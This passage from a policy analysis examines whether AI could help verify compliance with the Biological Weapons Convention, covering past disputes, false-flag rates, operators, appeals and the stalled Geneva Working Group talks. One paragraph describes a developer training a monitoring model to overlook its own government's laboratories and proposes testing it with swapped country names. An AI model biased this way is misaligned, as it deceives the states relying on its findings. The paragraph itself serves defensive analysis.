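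Software would probably have made the original case look stronger. The American reports listed some 400 alleged attacks, and Haig's report claimed military activity at the time and place of every lethal one. But when the joint team questioned three families who had lived ten metres apart, they could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. A program that compared such dates with military records would have found a pattern that the interviewers had helped create.

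### Cuba's crop pests

An American anti-drug spray plane crossed Cuba on 21 October 1996, about two months before the insect *Thrips palmi* turned up there. Both countries agreed that the flight had taken place, but the United States said the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner below him, and Cuba said he had released the insects. Ian Soutar, the British ambassador who chaired the 1997 meeting, said that members could not establish a causal link between the flight and the infestation, according to a news report published by the Federation of American Scientists.

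The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that neither side arranged an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from, and that Cuba did not challenge the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not spread insects. Cuba asked for a body to investigate, but the United States objected and Cuba let the matter drop. Members appear to have had only one day of the three-day meeting for arguments.

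The 1997 BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* records that some members thought the meeting had left questions unresolved, while others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. Twelve states then sent written comments. That December, Soutar told members that the technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible. Genetic tests might have narrowed down the insects' origin but could not have shown who brought them to Cuba.

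### Russia's claims about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty in American-funded laboratories there. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) began with a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry. An analyst might notice military money in a civilian laboratory as a possible sign of a violation, but Western governments had funded work in such laboratories since the Soviet breakup partly to stop weapons expertise from spreading.

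According to The Trench, Russia described many of its documents as classified although they had been on public websites for years. The United States had listed the projects in its CBM reports, and scientists had published papers on their work. The laboratories destroyed microbes to prevent an accidental release, following World Health Organization advice, but Russia said Ukraine had done so to hide illegal work.

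In September 2022, 89 member states heard presentations from Russia, Ukraine and the United States at eight closed sessions under Article V (Quinn 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*), but they reached no consensus. Eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many rejected its claims, according to *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

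Russia then turned to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate its complaint, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*. The commission would have included both Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if nobody had a veto. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing.

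The weak evidence explains the vote, but the two sides also had no investigator they both trusted. Georgia had already tried to answer similar accusations about a laboratory in Tbilisi by inviting other countries' experts to visit it in 2018. Russia declined, arguing that such visits have no formal status under the BWC. Governments could also abuse Article V to air political grievances, according to Think Global Health. An accuser with its own AI system could make this worse by adding a list of flagged laboratories to its case with almost no effort.

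### How much proof is enough?

BWC members have never agreed how strong the evidence must be before they act. During the yellow rain dispute, the former Reagan official Douglas Feith argued that waiting for scientific certainty would have endangered thousands of people. Meselson and his colleagues replied that the US government had skipped its own standard checks and treated a hypothesis as a conclusion.

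Tucker proposes matching the standard of proof to the action. To express concern or ask for an inspection, a government would need to show only that a breach is more likely than not, as in a civil lawsuit. To persuade others to punish a state, it would need evidence close to the standard of a criminal trial. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of good methods, not from careless work.

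In the illustrative system with 10,000 sites, about 4 per cent of flags were correct, far below even the lower standard. Raising that figure to 50 per cent would require further evidence that is about 22 times as likely to turn up at a site breaking the ban as at a compliant one. Raising it to 95 per cent, a rough stand-in for the criminal standard, would require evidence about 420 times as likely. A flag alone is therefore enough to justify a private question but not a public accusation.

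### What AI would add to the dispute

Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that an AI system could flag too much in open states, which are usually richer, and monitor too little in states with little data. Suppose two countries each have 100 laboratories, including one that violates the ban. Outsiders can see the records of 90 laboratories in the first country but only ten in the second. If the violator is as likely as any other laboratory to be visible, and the system catches 90 per cent of the violators whose records it can see, its chance of catching the violator is 81 per cent in the open country and 9 per cent in the closed one. The open country would also get about nine times as many false flags.

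If published documents could be used against the governments that released them, governments would have a reason to publish less. Russia has already used old public documents against Ukraine. A fairer system would report how much it could monitor in each country and mark the rest "unknown" instead of "clear".

Explaining the flags is a harder problem. A diplomat can check a flag that rests on a few invoices, but a model might also base a score on hundreds of faint signals that mean little individually. Its explanation afterwards could sound sensible but might not reflect how it reached the score. Combining faint signals is one of the main reasons for using AI, so requiring every flag to rest on a few checkable records would make the system fairer but less sensitive.

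A country accused by another country's software would also wonder whether somebody had tampered with it. A developer could train a model to overlook its own government's laboratories, and publishing the code would not necessarily reveal this, because a model's behaviour depends largely on its training. Outsiders could test for this bias by giving the model the same invented records under different countries' names. They would need a saved copy of the version that produced the flag, since a company may update its model before the accused state can reply.

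A government may know which institute to examine because it has a secret source inside, and disclosing that could get the source killed. But few other states are persuaded by a charge they must take on trust. The 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Tucker quotes, dismissed American appeals to secret evidence on yellow rain, saying that states must judge such matters "on the basis of evidence presented". One compromise is to use intelligence to decide where to look and then build the case from records that others can examine, though this would not be possible for some true accusations.

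### Who could operate it?

| Operator | Access to data | Trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its own intelligence, public data and restricted CBM reports | Low among its rivals | That state pays |
| A group of willing states | Pooled trade records and some shared intelligence | Good inside the group, weaker outside it | Shared among the group |
| The BWC's support unit | CBM reports and public data, but no intelligence of its own | Fairly high, because it serves all members | Far more than its present budget |
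| A new organisation | Whatever its members agree to provide | Potentially the highest | Probably the highest, especially with inspectors |
| Several rival systems | Whatever each owner has | Depends on whether rivals reach the same result | Much duplicated work |

A single powerful state could start running the system soonest. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that countries such as the United States have the technology and analysts to monitor treaties themselves, while many others have to rely on international organisations. Those other countries would have the most reason to distrust an American system, because they could not check its results. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, some governments are likely to resist any arrangement that one country or company seems to control. Having a group of willing states run the system would reduce this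 resistance a little, but if its members were mostly Western, the group would face the same objections as the Australia Group.

The support unit's neutrality would help, but *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons* (Donaldson, 2024) calls it "severely under-resourced". Twenty analysts at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, more than the combined cost of the unit and the BWC's meetings in 2023. A new organisation could have more staff and clearer powers, but members would have to agree to create it, which they failed to do in 2001.

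Rival systems look most promising, because independent checks worked in the yellow rain case. The American charge lost credibility when other laboratories, including the US Army's own, tested the samples. Just as those laboratories tested shared samples, each country could run the same fixed set of records through its own AI model. If American, Chinese and Indian systems all flagged the same plant, the accused state would find it hard to blame American bias. But the systems could all be wrong if the records were false, and if they disagreed, each government could choose the result it preferred. The support unit might keep the records and pass on questions, which would cost much less than running a system itself.

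### Replies and appeals

Smith and colleagues want findings to remain open to challenge and people to remain responsible for them. Under the pilot proposed in Georgetown Security Studies Review, members could request consultations under Article V if a state's written reply left questions open. Existing deadlines call for an informal meeting within 30 days of a request and the formal one within 60.

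A veterinary institute might appear to have bought far more growth medium than its known products need. An analyst would first check the invoices and drop the matter if the software had misread a quantity. Otherwise, a named official would decide whether to send the government a private question with the records attached. The government might answer that the institute makes a vaccine under contract and offer to show the contract to an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The official would then close the question or explain in writing why the answer was inadequate.

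A government with a weapons programme would also use its right of reply, and might produce a convincing forged contract. The reply would still be useful, because it would commit the government to a dated account that others could compare with later evidence. UNSCOM caught Iraq this way when Iraq changed its story about the filling machines at Salman Pak.

Someone other than the system's operator would need to hear an appeal. In their paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik call for an appeals process but leave members to decide which body should receive the evidence and what would count as proof. A panel of scientists from countries outside the dispute could at least rule on narrow questions, such as whether a translation was correct or a laboratory had followed its own procedures. Governments would still decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

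Publishing the system's methods would make appeals fairer, but it could also help a violator learn what the system looks for. Members could publish the data sources, error rates and rules for handling flags while letting only independent auditors see the exact settings. An accused state would then have to trust the auditors, so it should have a say in choosing them.

### Grading compliance

Zakaria and Naik's scale has five grades: full, substantial, satisfactory, unsatisfactory and incomplete compliance. The grades depend on whether a state reports and has adequate safeguards, such as rules for laboratories and DNA manufacturers. A state whose safeguards are inadequate in every category can still be graded "satisfactory" if it improves each year. If it makes no progress for more than five years despite help, it may face a closer review and visits. A state that sends no reports is graded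 "incomplete", but Zakaria and Naik stress that this does not mean it has broken the ban.

This would be a good way to decide who needs help, but "full compliance" is a misleading label for a state that could still be running a secret programme. The paper also offers a version that rates a state's "resilience", meaning its readiness to detect and deter violations. That name describes the scale much better, and according to the paper, this version would not require a political judgement on compliance.

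Findings of an actual violation are separate. After investigating an incident, members would classify it as accidental neglect, wilful neglect, malicious intent or unknown intent. The last option is useful because it would let them record that something had gone wrong without claiming to know why.

### Equal access

Developing countries have long complained that richer ones care more about controlling biotechnology than sharing it. Smith and colleagues argue that access to tools affects the treaty's legitimacy, because Article X makes cooperation a right and an obligation. They report that many poorer countries lack the computing power, data storage and cybersecurity that AI monitoring needs. A health ministry with two officials and paper files could not run its own analysis to challenge a finding, and might have to hire a company from the country that accused it.

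Smith and colleagues recommend treating digital systems and training as part of Article X assistance. Members could pay for translation, record-keeping and independent experts to help an accused state reply. Giving every government the full detection system would be riskier, because a violator could run its own records through it and see whether they were flagged. Shared access to the records and to expert help would give an accused state most of what it needs to reply, with less of that risk.

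Zakaria and Naik suggest that states that fail to report for several years might lose some assistance. That could pressure a government that refuses to cooperate, but it would also take money from governments that do not report because they cannot afford the staff.

### When a state ignores a finding

If a state refuses to answer and its accusers go to the Security Council, a permanent member can still veto action against itself or an ally. Roberts (2001) argues that the major powers' special status in the UN increasingly depends on their ability to enforce such treaties. They can hardly enforce a treaty together when one of them is accused of violating it.

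A different voting rule could at least make an investigation easier to start. In *The BWC*, Klotz and Sims describe two kinds that negotiators considered for the failed protocol. Under a "green-light" rule, an investigation needs enough votes in favour, while under a "red-light" rule it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Russia's 2022 request failed under the Council's green-light rule, with two votes for, three against and ten abstentions. It would have gone ahead under a red-light rule that required a majority of all 15 members to stop it. An investigation might have cleared Ukraine, but governments could also use a red-light rule to harass their opponents with weak charges.

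The General Assembly offers a limited way around the veto. In December 1980 it approved the yellow rain investigation over Soviet opposition, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. The Assembly could send experts to the region but could not make Laos or Vietnam admit them.

Governments that remain convinced can act without the UN by refusing export licences, ending research partnerships or imposing sanctions. These measures work better if many countries join in, which is another reason to base a charge on records they can all check. Some governments may use force on much weaker evidence. On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, saying it had made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. Tucker writes that the public evidence was one soil sample that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed.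 The factory's owner sued the US government.

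## What have governments proposed and agreed so far?

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to "enforce" the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system ...". He hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". He had just blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and complained that many countries were still doing dangerous research on pathogens. That suggests he was at least as worried about laboratory accidents as about secret weapons programmes. These two problems call for different systems, because an accident in a peaceful laboratory does not breach Article I.

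The United States had opposed verification since it rejected the protocol in 2001. During Trump's first term, American officials held an event in Geneva called "BWC Compliance: Is Verification Feasible?" In *Remarks at the USG side event*, Poblete (2018) promised delegates a preview of the American assessment of legally binding measures. Seven years later, the president promised a verification system, but neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan for one.

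The fullest public explanation came on 15 December 2025, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event during the annual meeting of BWC members in Geneva. The American flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), invited delegates to discuss "What exactly is AI?" and how it could help against biological weapons. According to The Trench, DiNanno thought AI could:

- improve CBM reports and help governments to compile them;
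- flag potentially problematic research;
- monitor relevant supply chains;
- detect a biological incident early and help to trace its source;
- improve the screening of DNA orders.

Most of these uses would help a government manage its own laboratories, companies and outbreaks, and DiNanno presented supply-chain monitoring as a national task too. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Energy then described general uses of AI, such as developing drugs. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification and make sure it worked, the speakers avoided the question.

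The United States did submit a working paper to the members' meeting that day, but it was probably just a prepared statement. Russian objections had limited the meeting to procedural business, so delegations handed in the statements they would have made in the debate, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). There were 44 such papers. When the Working Group met the following August, its only paper was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The US government appears to have published no design, pilot project or budget for the system since the speech.

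### Empty promise or political opening?

Jean Pascal Zanders, the arms control researcher who writes The Trench, sees almost no substance in the proposal. He argues that officials would have produced a concept note or a working paper if it were real. He also notes that Trump improvised about nuclear weapons and AI in general but kept to his script on verification, which suggests that he did not know the subject well. The passage came between complaints about other countries and an attack on the UN, an odd place to invite governments to cooperate. A delegate who attended an American briefing that December told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no concrete vision.

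The president's delivery is weak evidence, since leaders often read out policies that their officials have worked on for months. The lack of a paper is much stronger evidence, and each meeting without one has strengthened it.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts that AI cannot solve the verification problem but thinks that critics of the details are overlooking a political opportunity. Trump had spoken in favor of verification after the United States had resisted it for decades, and Russia, which often obstructs BWC talks, had called the idea "brilliant". The Working Group was already meeting and could build on this support. Fluegel thinks Trump might stay interested if the plan gave the United States a way to export its AI technology. Poorer countries could receive American tools for biomedical research and for writing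 CBM reports, and the United States could count this as the cooperation that Article X requires. Fluegel warns that the opportunity will disappear unless other governments act quickly.

Fluegel published his article on 4 December 2025. Eleven days later, Russia's objections cut the annual meeting from three days to one, so Russia was no easier to work with even though it had praised Trump's idea. Fluegel was right that the proposal had attracted political attention. Zanders could recall only three earlier visits by an American official of DiNanno's rank or higher in 29 years of BWC meetings. A year later, though, the attention had produced little to negotiate over.

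In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) discusses an agreement to limit the use of AI for making biological weapons. His doubts also apply to an agreement on AI monitoring. He argues that governments accept such limits only when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they need to act on it. He sees little sign that China or Russia wants a serious discussion with Washington. An agreement without China would be of limited value, but China might join talks mainly to slow American progress. He also thinks each extra participant makes agreement harder, which rules out starting at the UN. He thinks dual use makes controls hard to design, and that checking from a distance is difficult without the other state's consent.

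The BWC fits poorly with Lewis's conditions, since governments agreed to it in 1972 partly because they thought the weapons had little value. But they reached agreement only by leaving out inspections, so his conditions may still hold for a treaty with real checks. The conditions matter less for voluntary projects, which can start without China or Russia.

Other proposals have also treated AI as a danger to control rather than as a monitoring tool. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article I of the BWC already covers weapons designed with AI, so a new ban would help only if it added something the treaty lacks, such as limits on AI systems or a way of checking them.

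### The Working Group

Any AI system for the BWC as a whole would have to be negotiated in Geneva. The 2022 review conference set up the Working Group there to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics are scientific developments, cooperation under Article X, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states that come under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The conference also asked it to propose two permanent bodies, one to review science and technology and another to organise cooperation and assistance. Under its mandate, the group must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the next review conference, due in 2027, or to an earlier special conference.

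In December 2024 a single state blocked agreement. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, then hoped to finish by December 2025. Delegates spent a week that month going through a 29-page draft and had only just reached page 21 when time ran out. About half the text was agreed. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for non-governmental groups, complained in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. Members scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

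The session in February made modest progress. In August delegates worked from a draft in which text agreed in formal meetings was highlighted in green and text agreed only informally in yellow. On the first day several delegations refused to agree formally to yellow passages, although their own colleagues had accepted the wording in private. Meyer said he was "really disappointed" and adjourned the meeting early, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Progress was faster after that, and by the end of August 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow.

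That figure makes the report look closer to adoption than it was. The remaining 6.5 per cent included some of the hardest disputes, and no passage binds any state until every state accepts the whole document. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), Meyer told delegates on 20 August that he had "no doubt" some of them would reopen green text in December.

### The planned group on verification

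Under the draft, the 2027 review conference would create an open-ended working group (one that any member can join) on compliance and verification. The group would develop concrete measures to build confidence that states are complying and to detect and deter violations. It would also consider verification methods, which could include AI. When members discussed the idea in August 2025, many supported a group that could meet for 20 working days a year, according to CBW Events (2025).

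By February 2026 there was "a clear consensus" that the group should exist, but members still disagreed about what it should do. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in the 2022 mandate. Some delegates objected to the word "possible", arguing that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others replied that a system built on binding rules could also have voluntary parts. In August the United States raised questions about "legally-binding", which is in some tension with its president's promise to enforce the treaty.

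The other dispute was about which parts of the treaty to verify. The United States wanted to cover only Article I and Article II, which requires members to destroy their weapons or turn them to peaceful use. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, so that the system would also examine whether richer countries share their technology. An AI system limited to the American scope might search trade records for signs of a weapons programme, while one that covered Article X might also search them for exports that a government had unfairly refused.

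The Dutch delegation, which led the talks on this part of the draft, offered a compromise in August based on the wording of Article I. According to a UN transcript, the new group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch said they had deliberately avoided being too specific about what the experts should discuss. By the end of the week, almost all of this part was green. Governments had therefore nearly agreed to discuss verification, without having agreed on any method for it.

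### What stayed in dispute

Export controls divided exporting and importing countries much as they had in the 1990s. On 20 August delegates spent a long time on a clause calling on members to keep their transfer rules consistent with the BWC. China wanted the clause to mention Article X, and Iran wanted it to cover export control regimes. The United States proposed another clause describing national controls as important for preventing proliferation, and Belarus asked who would decide what counted as proliferation. By the end of the session members had agreed on part of the text.

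This dispute could limit an AI system's access to suppliers' sales records, because the governments that refuse exports hold many of those records. A government that has been refused a fermenter is unlikely to support software that tracks its other purchases.

Meyer set aside two more disputes so that the August talks could move on: whether the bodies members were creating should also decide by consensus, and what the annual meeting of members should do. That meeting is supposed to handle budgets, but it has done nothing beyond formalities since 2022 because Russia objects to the rules on observers. In 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva and adopted an agenda but not a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They would not have been able to properly consider a proposal to pay for AI analysts.

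The Working Group's tenth session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days left in its mandate. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). He urged members to agree on the report that week so that the review conference could act on it without delay. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that members had not yet agreed on it when the session opened.

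If they succeed, the 2027 conference can set up the two permanent bodies and the verification group, though it too must approve them by consensus. The conference could in theory create the same bodies even if they fail, but Guthrie doubts it would, because many governments would not want to pay for another four years of talks that might lead nowhere. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), some delegates were already wondering about using another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X to argue about, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would offer little basis for monitoring a state secretly developing them.

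### What consensus would mean for an AI system

As in the Ad Hoc Group, the consensus rule lets one government block a proposal that all the others support. If ten governments had doubts about an AI system, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of eventually accepting it, the chance that all ten would accept it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently. For example, Iran and Russia, which had raised objections in recent sessions, agreed shortly before the August talks to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

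Consensus only requires each government to prefer the whole package to no agreement, so supporters can win over doubters by offering something else they want. Fluegel's suggestion seems most useful here. A country that cares little about verification might accept an AI system that came with computing power, training and better disease surveillance. But a government that wanted to protect a covert programme would have no reason to accept any package likely to expose it.

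The consensus rule would matter even more once a system was running. If the body in charge needed consensus before asking about a flagged laboratory, the state that owned the laboratory could block the question. To prevent this, members would need to let staff send routine questions without a vote, or use majority voting, as the failed protocol would have done for investigations. Still, unanimous approval of the system would have one advantage, because an accused state would find it harder to reject methods it had accepted.

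The timetable is slow even if all goes well. CBW Events (2025) describes the verification group as part of a first phase, whose results would go to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Substantive negotiations would begin only after that. At 20 days a year, the group would have about 100 working days before 2032, compared with about 60 for the present Working Group. Any AI model it examined in 2028 would be long out of date by the time a treaty came into force, so the group would do better to agree on what data a system may use and what tests it must pass, and leave the choice of software until later.

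### Steps that need no treaty change

Much of what DiNanno described could start without a new treaty, and some of it without anyone else's permission.

| Step | Who has to agree | What it could provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government uses AI itself | That government | Better CBM reports, closer oversight of its own laboratories, and leads about other states | Its rivals have little reason to trust the leads |
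| Several governments run a pilot | The volunteers | Tests of the software on real reports, with real replies | A state with a covert programme can stay away |
| A coalition pools its trade records | Its members, and any companies whose records they need | A way to match sales and purchases across borders | It lacks sales by non-members |
| A review conference changes the CBM forms or pays for analysts | All members, by consensus | More useful data, and analysis by a neutral body | Governments could still decline to report |
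| Members adopt a verification protocol | All members during the talks, then each state that joins | A legal duty to share data or admit inspectors | It would bind only the states that joined |

AI is easiest to introduce at the national level, and voluntary reporting is already growing. By December 2025, members had submitted 117 confidence-building measure (CBM) reports for the year, the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). The United States could use AI to prepare its own report and publish the error rates, which would give other governments firmer evidence than a speech.

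A pilot could go further by having outsiders question a government about what the software found. NTI suggests an assessment process for the BWC based on the Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts and a country's own officials review how well the country could handle a health emergency. AI could prepare the questions for a similar review of laboratories and biosecurity laws. The pilot would show how many false alarms the software raises and how much work it takes to resolve them, though it would probably not catch violators.

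A coalition of exporting countries could try something closer to detection. If its members shared sales records for fermenters and growth medium, software could look for a buyer that had spread a large order across several countries. Lewis's point about numbers favours this route, since a dozen like-minded governments can agree on more than 189 can. The members could also sign a binding agreement without amending the BWC. But countries that resent the Australia Group would probably object to the coalition too, and they might harden their position in the Working Group if the coalition started work before the dispute over transfers was settled. The coalition could reduce that risk by admitting any state that shared its own records, and by showing buyers the entries about them before raising a concern with anyone else.
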